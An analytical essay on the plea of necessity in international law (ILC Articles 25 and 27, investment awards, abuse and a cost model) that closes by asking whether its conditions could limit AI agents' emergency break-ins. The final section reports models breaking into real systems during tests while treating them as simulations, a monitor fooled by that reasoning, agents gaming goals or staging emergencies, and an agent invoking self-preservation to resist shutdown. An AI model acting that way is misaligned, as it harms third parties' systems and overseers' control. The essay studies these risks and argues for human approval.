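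Article 25 may cover both justification and excuse. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, considers the view that a justified person has an undefeated reason to act and would have had an excuse even without that reason. The government that releases water from a cracked dam can still plead necessity if it turns out that the dam would have held. In that case it looks merely excused, because it can only say that its mistake was reasonable. If the dam was about to fail, the government had an undefeated reason to release the water and looks justified.

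### Article 27 and the return of the obligation

Article 27 covers what happens after a state relies on necessity or another of the six circumstances. Paragraph (a) preserves the duty to comply "if and to the extent that" the circumstance no longer exists. Paragraph (b) preserves "the question of compensation for any material loss caused by the act".

Under the first paragraph, the obligation revives as the emergency eases. A government emerging from a financial crisis may therefore have to pay part of what it owes before it can pay everything.

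Paddeu gives the example of a state that must deliver ten tonnes of rice to another state on the first day of every month. An emergency lasts from 10 February to 15 July, so the state misses five deliveries. It must deliver again on 1 August. Paragraph (b) leaves open whether it must also pay for the losses caused by the fifty missing tonnes.

Debts differ from deliveries because the debtor can usually pay later. In the French railway company's case, Manton recounts, the umpire held that Venezuela still had to pay when it could. Belgium took the same view of Greece's debt in the 1930s, but Greece thought necessity might even reduce what it owed. If Belgium was right, the obligation revives and the creditor recovers the original sum, so compensation matters only for losses caused by the delay.

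"Material loss" is narrower than the damage a wrongdoer must repair. Manton takes it to exclude both people's pain and suffering and affronts to a state's dignity. A 1999 draft published by the United Nations referred to "material harm or loss", but the final text omits "harm".

The ILC did not say when compensation is due because it thought the range of situations was too wide for detailed rules. It left the invoking state to agree on payment with the affected states. That is little help when the invoking state denies owing anything, as Paddeu says invoking states usually have.

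### Hungary's concession and the investment awards

In 1997 the ICJ recorded that Hungary had "expressly acknowledged" that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. The court did not say whether international law required such compensation, and did not need to, because the plea failed.

Crawford relied on Hungary's concession when he urged the International Law Commission to provide for compensation. He said it would have been "intolerable" for Hungary to plead that it could not bear the project's costs while imposing severe costs on Czechoslovakia. Crawford had been one of Hungary's counsel, so his later support for the principle is not wholly independent of the concession.

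Investment tribunals have given almost every possible answer.

| Case | Did the plea succeed? | What the tribunal said about compensation |
|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | No | Argentina would have owed it even if the plea had succeeded |
| *LG&E* (2006) | Yes, mainly under the treaty's emergency clause | The investor had to bear its losses from the period of necessity |
| *Enron* and *Sempra* (2007) | No | The tribunal decides if the two sides cannot agree |
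| *BG* (2007) | No | Necessity could not excuse Argentina from paying compensation under the treaty |
| *EDF* (2012) | No | Argentina should have compensated the investors at some reasonable point |
| *Urbaser* (2016) | Yes | No damages, mainly because the claimants were responsible for the investment's failure |
| *South American Silver v. Bolivia* (2018) | No | Necessity does not remove the duty to pay for expropriated property |

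The *CMS* tribunal read Article 27 as if it required payment. The committee that reviewed the award in 2007 corrected this, pointing out that the article only leaves the question open. The *LG&E* tribunal made the opposite mistake, reasoning that Argentina owed nothing because necessity precludes wrongfulness. Under Article 27, a state may still owe compensation when wrongfulness is precluded. The tribunal's result is easier to defend under the treaty's emergency clause, since a state that meets the clause has committed no breach.

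*BG* concerned a different treaty, between the United Kingdom and Argentina. Paddeu reads the award as finding a possible duty to pay in that treaty, so it offers little guidance on whether states that have made no such promise must pay. The Bolivian case is also of limited help, because the law on expropriation already requires payment. A government may take property for an urgent public need if it pays, but it cannot then use the same need to avoid paying.

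In *EDF*, the tribunal treated Argentina's failure to compensate as one reason for rejecting the plea. The annulment committee defended this reasoning by saying that necessity is temporary by nature. Paddeu replies that this explains why the rice deliveries must resume in August, but not why the state should pay for the ones it missed.

### Whether custom requires payment

Paddeu concludes that customary law contains no duty to compensate. She finds that just over a dozen of nearly 200 states have expressed a view. Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom accepted that the duty might arise in cases of necessity, and Hungary and Slovakia acknowledged it in litigation. France and Chile opposed it when commenting on the ILC's drafts, and Argentina and Zimbabwe opposed it in arbitration. The other states that expressed a view were vague or cautious.

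A five-to-four split among states does not establish a general practice. Several also had money at stake, since Slovakia hoped to receive compensation, and Argentina and Zimbabwe hoped to avoid paying it. Hungary's statement deserves more weight than theirs because it went against Hungary's own interest.

The older cases are also weak support for a duty to compensate. In the Neptune arbitration, only one of the five commissioners, Pinkney, endorsed the duty, and he had already rejected Britain's plea of necessity. After the Caroline raid, the British envoy Lord Ashburton wrote that compensation "might perhaps have been admitted" if the ship had been innocent private property, but he withdrew the letter and cut the passage. In 1894 a Nicaraguan general seized two tugboats from American banana traders to move troops. An arbitrator later said full compensation must follow such a seizure, but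 Nicaragua had already agreed not to dispute liability.

Manton relies on the *Orinoco* case of 1905, in which the umpire said that Venezuela had replaced its obligation to the French company with a "duty of compensation". Paddeu explains the payment as the compensation ordinarily owed for expropriating foreign property. Her explanation is plausible, though the umpire based his reasoning on Venezuela's self-preservation.

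Paddeu's conclusion depends partly on whether necessity is treated as a justification or an excuse. If it is a justification, the state has done nothing wrong, and anyone seeking compensation must find a rule that requires it. If it is an excuse, the state has committed a wrong and would ordinarily owe reparation, so the question is how much of that duty the excuse removes. Paddeu acknowledges this, but points out that anyone who treats necessity as an excuse must explain why it removes some consequences of the wrong and not others.

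### Should the invoking state always pay?

Stephen Schwebel, an American member of the ILC, proposed in 1980 that the invoking state should fully compensate an innocent state for its losses. The main argument for his proposal is that the invoking state chose to put its own interest first, and the affected state had no say. Without a duty to pay, a government could take risks at home and let its neighbours bear the cost of its rescue.

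Crawford added a practical reason for compensation in 1999. States will be less willing to help ships in distress if they have to bear the loss when one pollutes the harbour that shelters it. The same may be true of necessity, since a neighbour that expects payment for its lake water has less reason to close the sluices.

Roberto Ago thought that the invoking state should sometimes pay in full and sometimes not at all. One reason is that the affected state is not always innocent. Manton gives the example of a fire that starts in one state and threatens a nuclear plant just across the border. If the first state cannot or will not put it out, and its neighbour's firefighters cross the border and damage property, it would be odd to make the neighbour pay for all the damage.

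The affected state may also have lost nothing by the breach. Samuel Pufendorf thought that someone who destroys another's property to save their own should bear only part of the loss if both properties would otherwise have been destroyed. Requiring a state to pay full compensation also seems unfair when it acts for everyone's benefit. A state that moves a derelict satellite out of a crowded orbit protects every country that uses the orbit, including the satellite's owner, so there is a case for sharing the cost.

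Another objection is that a duty to pay could make the plea worthless. Austria warned the ILC that a loosely worded provision might undercut the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness. An investor usually wants only money, so a government that wins on necessity and then pays the full claim has gained very little. The objection is weaker in disputes between states, where the plea may still spare a government from restoring what it took or apologising, and the payment can wait until the emergency has passed.

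Manton argues that the invoking state should always have a duty to pay for material loss, but that a tribunal should adjust the amount. Suppose a gas company was worth $100 million before a financial crisis. The crisis alone would have reduced its value to $60 million, and the government's emergency measures reduced it to $40 million. The measures caused $20 million of the loss, so the government should not have to pay for the other $40 million. The *Sempra* tribunal made a similar point when it said that the investor would not have "merrily sailed through" Argentina's crisis.

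Some tribunals have gone further and considered what a state can afford. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the tribunal in *Himpurna v. PLN* rejected an Indonesian state company's defence but reduced the award for lost profits, partly because full payment would tend to impoverish Indonesia. If a tribunal can reduce an award for that reason when the defence fails, it has a stronger case for doing so when a plea of necessity succeeds. But the more freely tribunals do this, the closer Manton's duty comes to Ago's view that some states should pay nothing, and the more of the cost falls on a state that did not cause the emergency.

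## Whether a narrow plea restrains states or gives them cover

A government that had to pay for every breach would gain little from inventing an emergency, but customary law does not clearly require it to pay. Much therefore depends on whether the conditions of Article 25 keep out false pleas. Manton thinks they do, and that the plea strengthens international law. Sloane fears that the conditions will weaken over time, while other critics complain that they are so strict that the plea rarely succeeds.

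### The safety valve and its critics

Manton makes two arguments for the plea. The first is that necessity lets a tribunal apply the law reasonably in individual cases where applying it to the letter would do great harm. South Africa gave an example in 1930, when it told a League of Nations conference that no state could be expected to "close its schools and universities and its courts" merely to meet its obligations. The second is that international law as a whole "must sometimes bend so that it does not break". A government facing ruin will probably put its own people first, whatever its legal obligations. If the law does not allow for this, the government will act outside it, whereas the plea requires it to argue its case under conditions that others can check.

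Roberto Ago accepted that the plea must be ruled out "wherever it is actually dangerous", but some critics think it is dangerous everywhere. In 1988 the legal scholar Philip Allott, whom Manton quotes, called necessity "the most persistent and formidable enemy of a truly human society".

Sloane is more measured, accepting that a risk of abuse is not in itself a reason to reject a defence. He values necessity in fields such as trade law, where treaties define it and effective institutions control it, but objects to a general plea that applies to every obligation with no such institutions to control it. His main fear is that the existence of Article 25 leads states to plead necessity when complying would be merely painful or inconvenient, and that with repeated use the high threshold will gradually "atrophy".

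Sloane also calls the plea "notoriously subject to abuse", citing Heathcote's *Circumstances Precluding Wrongfulness in the ILC Articles on State Responsibility* (2010). Manton cites the same chapter, but for the controversy over the plea's *perceived* abuse. In his view, governments such as Germany's in 1914 invoked the plea in name only.

Francisco Orrego Vicuña, who presided over the *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals, complained in 2011 that later decisions had "softened" necessity. He wondered whether the United States might now plead it over a financial crisis, or Spain over its unemployment. Manton rightly replies that the tribunals that were later more lenient to Argentina were mostly applying the easier test in the emergency clause of its treaty with the United States, not the customary plea. In 2013 Orrego Vicuña was disqualified from hearing a claim against India because his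 article and earlier awards together raised reasonable doubts about his impartiality on a similar clause.

Vaughan Lowe suggested doing without the plea. A country can let drivers break the speed limit in an emergency, or it can keep the limit absolute and trust the police not to prosecute someone rushing a patient to hospital. Both spare the driver, but Lowe thought allowing the exception might lead more people to speed. Manton answers that states have no central police force to exercise this discretion, and that nobody could say what standards would govern it.

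International law has nevertheless sometimes worked in Lowe's way, as when other states did not object to Britain's bombing of the Torrey Canyon. But a small state that breached a powerful neighbour's rights could not count on the same tolerance, so published conditions probably protect weak states better than goodwill does.

*Necessity 20 Years On*, an article on the limits of Article 25, makes the opposite complaint. It calls the "only way" condition "virtually impossible to prove" and concludes that the plea has not given states a significant safety valve. Manton partly agrees, warning that some tribunals have read the conditions so strictly that the plea may become practically useless. His thesis therefore describes what necessity could do if tribunals read the conditions as he recommends, more than what it has done so far.

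### How often states plead necessity and how often they win

The nearest thing to an official count is the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2017), which lists references to the ILC's Articles from 2001 to January 2016. Article 25, on necessity, appears in 14 decisions (13 by arbitral tribunals and one by the ICJ), 24 submissions by parties and one judge's separate opinion. Necessity is the most discussed of the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness, as the other five appear in only seven decisions between them.

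References to Article 25 rose from 11 in the years 2001 to 2009 to 28 in the shorter period that followed. References to the Articles in general also rose, but Article 25's share of them grew from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. These figures include mentions in which a tribunal or a party called the article irrelevant, so they do not measure how many states pleaded necessity or won. The count of submissions is also incomplete, because some courts do not publish them.

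The increase may not have lasted. A further UN compilation, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (April 2025), covers 88 new cases, mostly from February 2022 to January 2025, but its entry on Article 25 takes up less than a page.

The following list of rulings is incomplete. It leaves out national courts and every plea that stayed in diplomatic letters.

| Period | Accepted | Rejected | Not decided |
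|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | *Orinoco* (1905), in substance; French railway company v. Venezuela (1905), on Manton's reading | *Neptune* (1797); Ottoman debt (1912) | Belgium v. Greece (1939) |
| 1980 to mid-2001 | None | *Lafico* (1991); Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros (1997); *Saiga* (1999) | Yugoslavia v. Belgium (pleaded in 1999) |
| Since the ILC adopted Article 25 | *LG&E* (2006), mainly under a treaty clause; *Urbaser* (2016) | West Bank barrier (2004); *CMS* (2005); *Enron* and *Sempra* (2007, both annulled); *BG* (2007); *National Grid* (2008); *Funnekotter v. Zimbabwe* (2009); *Suez* (2010); *Total* (2010); *Impregilo* (2011); *EDF* (2012); *Von Pezold* (2015); *South American Silver* (2018) | *Continental Casualty* (2008) and *El Paso* (2011), both decided under a treaty clause |

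On this list, tribunals ruled on the plea three times between 1980 and 2001 and 15 times afterwards, accepting it in two of the 15. Manton wrote in early 2016 that tribunals applying Argentina's other investment treaties had rejected the plea "on every occasion". The *Urbaser* tribunal, applying one of those treaties, accepted it that December.

Sloane also sees a "striking growth" in pleas and attributes it partly to a widespread sense of crisis and partly to the Articles, whose treaty-like wording gives governments and tribunals a ready-made formula. The list does not separate these causes. The ILC adopted Article 25 in 2001, and Argentina's economy collapsed a few months later. Eleven of the 15 later rulings concern that crisis, and the other four are hardly more than in the two decades before. Investors had also gained the right to sue states directly under treaties, so tribunals would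 have heard more pleas even if governments had been no readier to make them.

Sloane's evidence of the plea's growth goes beyond rulings. It includes European governments' suggestions in 2011 that they might suspend passport-free travel because of arrivals from North Africa, and arguments for preventive war and for closing borders to refugees. Some examples are scholars' proposals or points that judges raised themselves, as the ICJ did over the West Bank barrier. The examples show that necessity has become a more familiar argument, but not that it leads states to break more obligations.

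### Why the success rate settles so little

Two wins in 15 could mean that the plea works well, if governments obey the law because they know a weak claim will fail. It could also mean that the rule is useless because even states with real emergencies lose, or that abuses are happening where no court can see them.

The cases that reach a tribunal are not a fair sample either. An affected state may leave a strong plea unchallenged, as Liberia did after the Torrey Canyon bombing, while an investor who has lost $100 million has a strong reason to sue. A state can also lose in court and still get what it wanted. The ICJ rejected Hungary's plea in 1997, but the Nagymaros dam has still not been built.

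Evidence of deterrence would have to come mainly from government archives, in cases where ministers dropped a plan to breach an obligation because lawyers told them they could not meet the conditions. Herbert Jenner's opinions of 1829 and 1832 are not examples, because he approved the measure both times. Finland's decision in 2023 not to board the NewNew Polar Bear comes closer, since the government held back for legal reasons, but there is no evidence that the limits of necessity were among them.

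If the rule were useless, states would lose even when they had faced a grave peril with no lawful way out, and governments would look for protection elsewhere. There is some evidence of both. The tribunals in *Enron* and *Sempra* read the rule strictly, and *Necessity 20 Years On* reports that states have begun to write emergency exceptions into their investment treaties because the general plea has helped them so little.

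Abuse of the plea is hardest to measure outside the courts. Researchers would need to collect the diplomatic notes and public statements in which states pleaded necessity and check how often the facts supported them. Article 25 does not require a state to announce its plea, so no complete record exists. The plea can also spread without any ruling. Lahmann's *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* reports that a growing number of states accept it for cyber operations. If these states start to rely on it, few of their claims are likely to come before a judge.

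The rulings so far are evidence against one part of Sloane's argument. If tribunals were lowering the threshold, they should have accepted the plea more often over time, but they accepted it in two of 15 rulings, ten years apart, which does not look like a trend. The rulings are much weaker evidence on whether governments have lowered the threshold for themselves.

### A hypothetical: 100 claimed emergencies

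Manton replies that the fear of false claims rests on what the lawyer Rupert Cross called the "bogus defence fallacy", the idea that the law must reject a genuine defence because people could fake it. People can fake self-defence too, and nobody proposes to abolish it. The possibility of fraud is therefore not enough to condemn a defence, but the amount of fraud still matters. Sykes (2015), in *Economic 'Necessity' in International Law*, points out that real economic necessity can be hard to observe, verify and distinguish from the results of a government's own excessive risk-taking. Tribunals will therefore accept some false claims and reject some genuine ones, and a rule that reduces one kind of mistake tends to increase the other.

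Suppose 100 governments each claim an emergency, and only ten of the emergencies are real. Each asks a tribunal in advance whether it may breach an obligation, and obeys the answer. Excusing a false claim costs the affected state $100 million. Refusing a true one costs $1 billion, after subtracting what the affected state is spared. The tribunal can apply one of three rules:

- With no exception, it refuses everyone.
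- With a narrow exception, it accepts six of the ten true claims and, by mistake, five of the 90 false ones.
- With a broad exception, it accepts all ten true claims and 60 of the false ones.

| Rule | Cost of refusing true claims | Cost of excusing false claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| Narrow exception | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
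| Broad exception | $0 | $6 billion | $6 billion |

The narrow exception has the lowest total cost, and even the broad one costs less than having no exception. This ranking depends on the invented costs. The broad exception would be cheapest if refusing a true claim cost more than about 14 times as much as excusing a false one, instead of ten times. The narrow exception's advantage over no exception also depends on how tribunals read the conditions. If they accepted only one true claim and no false ones, the total would be $9 billion, nearly as much as with no exception. *Necessity 20 Years On* complains that such a strict reading makes the exception little better than none.

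In the example so far, the number of false claims has been the same under every rule. A wider exception would probably attract more of them, because more would succeed. The number of real emergencies stays at ten, because the wording of Article 25 does not affect how often earthquakes or epidemics occur. Suppose false claims rise from 90 to 108 under the narrow exception and to 240 under the broad one, while the tribunal's error rates stay the same.

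| Rule | False claims as a share of all claims | False claims excused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 90 per cent | 0 | $10 billion |
| Narrow exception | 92 per cent | 6 | $4.6 billion |
| Broad exception | 96 per cent | 160 | $16 billion |

The broad exception is now much worse than having none, and it becomes worse once there are more than 150 false claims. Sloane in effect fears that the narrow rule will become the broad one without anyone amending the text, which on these figures would more than triple the harm. But the figures do not support abolishing the plea, since the narrow exception still does less than half as much harm as having none.

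These totals assume that a tribunal hears every claim. Suppose instead that only 20 of the original 100 governments' claims can reach a tribunal, two true and 18 false, and that the other 80 governments act as they please. The totals become $9.2 billion with no exception, $8.1 billion with a narrow one and $8.4 billion with a broad one. The difference between the best rule and the worst shrinks from $5.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Most of the cost now comes from the 72 false claims that no tribunal hears, and tighter wording would reduce that cost only if governments followed it when nobody could enforce it.

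## Could these conditions bound an AI system's emergency exceptions?

A government can ignore Article 25 when no court can hear the case. Unlike the drafters of international law, the developer of an AI system can try to build the limits into the actor itself. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can often reach other people's machines. Their developers therefore have to decide whether an emergency ever permits an agent to interfere with one.

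### What an AI boundary constraint is

An AI boundary constraint is a rule that an AI system must not enter, alter or override what belongs to others without permission. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define the boundary itself in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), using examples including a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. Each separates the inside of a living system from its environment. A boundary has a passive part, through which the environment affects the inside, and an active part, through which the system affects the environment.

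Critch also gives a measure of how far the outside world gets past the boundary. Let V be the state of the inside, A the active part, P the passive part and E the environment, and let a prime mark the next moment. "Infiltration" is then the conditional mutual information

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

combined over time. It measures how much the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next state for someone who already knows its present inside and boundary. If the answer is nothing, every outside influence has come through the passive part.

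On a computer network, this measure does not distinguish a customer from an intruder, because both log in through the network connection and infiltration is zero in each case. Another of Critch's ideas works better. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, neither violates the other's boundary if each opens through its own decision process. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is permission from the owner of the system it enters.

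A related plan shows how a strict rule can prevent an AI system from helping people. The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, wants AI systems to keep people safe by protecting boundaries. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* interprets these as chiefly the boundaries of humans, and perhaps also those of nations and institutions. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple accepts that such a system could protect people from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's boundary. Patients could remove that obstacle by consenting to treatment. But a state might plead necessity when the boundary's owner refuses consent or can't be reached in time. If an AI system's boundary constraint had an exception for such situations, could the conditions of Article 25 keep it narrow?

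### Law-following AI and legal defences

Article 25 does not bind AI systems, so a developer who used its conditions would be borrowing them as a design for the system. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) therefore compares telling AI agents to follow the law to telling cows to follow it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research that borrows legal concepts as a "structural blueprint" for AI systems. They regard compliance with the law as a minimum, not a complete answer to AI safety.

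O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Law-Following AI*, arguing that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and that developers should design agents to refuse illegal acts, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the law of agency. A human agent who breaks the law on a principal's orders remains accountable, which stops the principal from profiting by shifting harm onto others.

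A rule against illegal acts does not settle what an AI agent should do in an emergency, because the law also contains defences. A law-following agent may do what necessity justifies but should refuse to do what necessity only excuses, even where a court would excuse a human for the same act. The agent's behaviour could therefore depend on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse, which lawyers dispute.

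Researchers also disagree about how strictly an agent should follow the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, suggest that agents probably shouldn't follow many laws perfectly, since people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic rules they support. They add that designers must choose a method of interpretation, which agents would then apply automatically and on a large scale. That choice could matter a great deal for Article 25. An agent controlling the floodgate in the earlier example would let the city flood if it used the literal reading, but would open the gate if it used the balancing reading.

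### Autonomous cyber defence and the plea

Two legal studies already apply the plea of necessity to autonomous cyber capabilities, which are software that performs tasks without a human directing it in real time. Both concern software used by states, and those states remain responsible for what it does.

Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, sees some advantages in the plea for autonomous cyber software. The software, like a government, could act without identifying the attacker. The defending state would also be less likely to be held responsible if the response spilled over into a blameless third country's networks.

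But the software would have to recognise a grave threat to an essential interest. Schmitt warns against relying on a list of critical infrastructure, because the interest behind the infrastructure must itself be essential. An attack on a nuclear facility's network, for instance, might not gravely affect any such interest. If the response seriously harmed another state's essential interests, the defending state could not escape responsibility by saying that it had not foreseen the harm. Schmitt argues more generally that the less control a state has over an operation, the more reasonable it is for it to bear the risk of mistakes.

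In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa, then a doctoral candidate at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, accepts these advantages but doubts that the software could judge whether Article 25's conditions are met. Stroppa argues that whether a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest depends on context and prediction. The software would probably also be unable to tell whether the obligation excludes the plea, whether its response would impair other states' essential interests, or whether its own state had contributed to the emergency. Stroppa would let such software act alone only in retorsion, and cautiously even then.

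The doubts about AI systems' ability are based on older technology. Stroppa's main example of an advanced defensive system won a competition in 2016. According to the workshop proceedings, by 2025 an OpenAI model was earning A+ grades on law school exams, and language models often came very close to human jurors in judging what is reasonable. A current model could write a competent memo on every condition of Article 25.

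Stroppa also relies on a French government statement that whether to plead necessity is a discretionary political decision, which a state must make case by case. This argument holds even if the technology improves, because an AI agent can be good at analysing a plea and still have no authority to make it.

### A faulty server floods a hospital

An AI agent runs a hospital's network. At three in the morning, a fault in a booking company's server makes it send the hospital millions of requests a minute. The hospital's monitoring software runs in a remote data centre, so bedside alarms use the same internet line and start to reach the nurses late. The agent discovers that the server still accepts its default password. It could log in and switch the server off, but that would breach an AI boundary constraint because the server belongs to someone else.

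In one version of the case, the hospital's firewall can block the traffic. In the other, the traffic fills the internet line before it reaches the firewall, and the internet provider, the company and the hospital's on-call engineer don't answer.

| Condition | The firewall can block the traffic | The line is full and nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Met, because patients' safety is at stake | Met for the same reason |
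| Grave and imminent peril | Met only until the agent blocks the traffic | Met if the records show that late alarms are endangering patients |
| Only way | Fails | Doubtful, because staff on the wards may be able to protect the patients |
| No serious impairment of others' essential interests | Unknown, because the agent cannot see what else the server does | Unknown for the same reason |
| The rule does not exclude the exception | Depends on the hospital's instructions to the agent | Depends on the same instructions |
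| No substantial contribution | Depends on what set off the fault | Depends on what set off the fault |

In Schmitt's terms, blocking the traffic is a passive defence because it happens entirely within the hospital's own network, while logging in to the company's server is an active defence. If blocking the traffic works, logging in to the server cannot be the only way to defend the network.

The claim also fails because the agent could call a human, even though a call would not itself stop the flood. The engineer might know another remedy or persuade the company to switch off its own server, and under Article 25 other people's cooperation counts as an alternative. If the engineer is asleep, the agent could tell the hospital's night staff that the alarms are unreliable, and they could check the patients in person. The break-in would not begin to look like the only way unless there were too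 few nurses to do this.

The agent would still not know whom the shutdown might hurt. The server might also dispatch ambulances for a rural district, and the agent could find out only by looking inside it, which would itself breach the constraint.

The hospital could expressly exclude the exception by instructing the agent never to log in to outside systems, even during an outage. The contribution bar would apply if the agent had changed a setting the evening before that made the company's server resend every failed request. An intention test would be hard to apply, since Kolt and colleagues warn that human-centred legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. The ILC's test of substantial contribution is easier to transfer because it depends on what caused the emergency.

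If the agent did meet every condition, it could only stop the flood. It could not copy the company's data or change the password, and it would have to let the company restart the server once the fault was fixed.

### Models that misread the evidence

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation.

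Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify their actions and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received, one at a time and without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately in the middle of a long task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

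In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

These rates do not predict how often a hospital's agent would break into a server, because the models were instructed to carry out attacks and ran without the usual safeguards. The models also wrongly dismissed the harm they were doing, which is different from inventing an emergency. But the same bias could distort a judgment about necessity. An agent working to restore a network might too readily conclude that the other company would suffer no harm and that no other remedy would work.

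Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that explicit instructions about permission can help where an agent's own assessment is unreliable.

### No exception, a narrow one, or a human decision

One argument for having no exception is that people whose systems are at risk can rely on the rule without wondering how a stranger's software will assess an emergency, and an attacker gains nothing by faking one. The agent can still use every lawful remedy, so the rule does harm only when all of these fail. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training is a partial precedent. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some especially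 high-stakes cases. A developer could set a firm rule against break-ins too. But defenders of any absolute rule must accept some terrible results. In the second version of the hospital case, patients might die while the agent had the password that could save them.

Letting the agent invoke a narrow exception itself is most attractive when harm is minutes away. Unlike a government, an agent can also be tested by running it through thousands of simulated emergencies and counting its mistakes. If it broke in wrongly only once in 100,000 cases and acted correctly in nearly every real emergency, it would be hard to justify letting patients die to uphold the rule.

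It is hard to know whether to trust such a result. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how serious the problem with Mythos 5 was. In the simulated replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, and a hospital should be just as cautious about an agent that had performed well in simulations.

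The third possibility is to let only a human grant the exception. This approach has support in Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, and the constitution gives it priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A human who has not spent hours on the task may also read the evidence more accurately, as the separate copies of Mythos 5 did.

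However, human approval takes time and can become a formality. Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An engineer woken at night could make the same mistake after reading only the agent's summary, so they should also see the traffic records.

The engineer also cannot give permission on the booking company's behalf. If the engineer approves the break-in, it becomes the hospital's decision, and the hospital must then defend it to the company or a court. This is a strength of the third approach, because the hospital, unlike the agent, has money, a reputation and legal duties.

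The third approach has the best support for now, as long as the agent can block traffic and take other lawful steps without asking. Where a delay of minutes could kill, the hospital can get permission in advance through a contract clause that lets it pause a supplier's faulty server. After the Torrey Canyon disaster, states similarly agreed on a treaty setting out when a coastal state could act against a foreign ship. A contract would not cover a stranger's server, but that is also the kind of server where the agent would know least about what harm switching it off might do.

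### Where the comparison with states is weakest

**Staged emergencies.** An attacker can flood a hospital with requests forged to look as if they come from a competitor's server. If the hospital's agent may switch off any server that endangers patients, the attacker can trick it into switching off the competitor's. Someone with access to the same model could also test fake emergencies on it in private until one worked, which nobody can do with a foreign government. The contribution bar does not prevent this, because the hospital did nothing to cause the emergency.

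The bar is more useful against an agent that brings about its own emergency. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a recurring tendency of AI agents to "game" measurements by finding shortcuts that appear to achieve a goal but depart from it. An agent kept from its goal by a boundary might let a small fault grow until the exception applied. The bar would need to cover omissions as well as acts, as in Hungary's case.

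Suppose 400 hospitals use copies of the same agent, and the faulty server floods them all. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to break in, the chance of at least one wrongful break-in is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. But the copies have the same training and see similar traffic, so their mistakes may not be independent. If they always made the same decision, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none broke in and a 1 per cent chance that all 400 did. Both cases average four wrongful break-ins, but the second carries a small risk of a much larger failure, so a developer would have to consider what happens if every copy acts on the exception at once.

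Copies also make it harder to say who contributed to an emergency. Critch discusses functional decision theory, under which an agent treats every system running the same decision procedure as part of itself. Applying this view to the contribution bar would sensibly stop an agent from relying on an emergency that another copy had caused. But if the booking company's server also ran a copy, the agent might conclude that there was no boundary between them to respect.

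**Compensation.** An agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay for the damage it does. O'Keefe and colleagues point out in the workshop proceedings that agents also lack a human's fear of prison or a damaged reputation. A duty to pay could still make the hospital or the developer more careful, and Schmitt's argument about control supports placing that duty on them. But the hospital may be insured, and the proceedings report that insurance does not seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity. A government that runs the agent may be immune from having to pay at all.

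A state judges its own emergency first partly because states are legally equal, so no authority stands above both it and the affected state. The hospital does have authority over the agent, so the only reason to let the agent judge first is lack of time. A state may also plead necessity to protect its own existence, but an agent should not be able to count its continued operation as an essential interest, because it could then resist being switched off and call that necessity. Allowing this would revive, for machines, the doctrine of self-preservation that Ago separated from the plea of necessity.

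### Which conditions carry over

Developers can build some of the conditions into an agent more easily than others.

| Condition | What a developer can build in | What still depends on people and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Only way | A list of lawful steps that the agent must try and record first | Someone to check that the list is complete |
| Obligations that exclude the plea | A list of acts that no emergency permits | A decision about what belongs on the list |
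| No more than the emergency requires | Time limits, and a ban on acts that nobody can undo | A check that the agent stopped in time |
| No substantial contribution | A search of the records of the agent and its copies | An investigator with access to those records |
| Grave and imminent peril | Minimum evidence, such as measured delays to alarms | A reviewer who can examine the evidence independently |
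| Essential interest | A short list, such as saving lives | A judgment about cases that the list did not foresee |
| No serious impairment of others' essential interests | A ban on acting when the agent does not know the effects | The affected company's account of what it would lose |
| Compensation | Nothing | A court, and an operator or developer able to pay |

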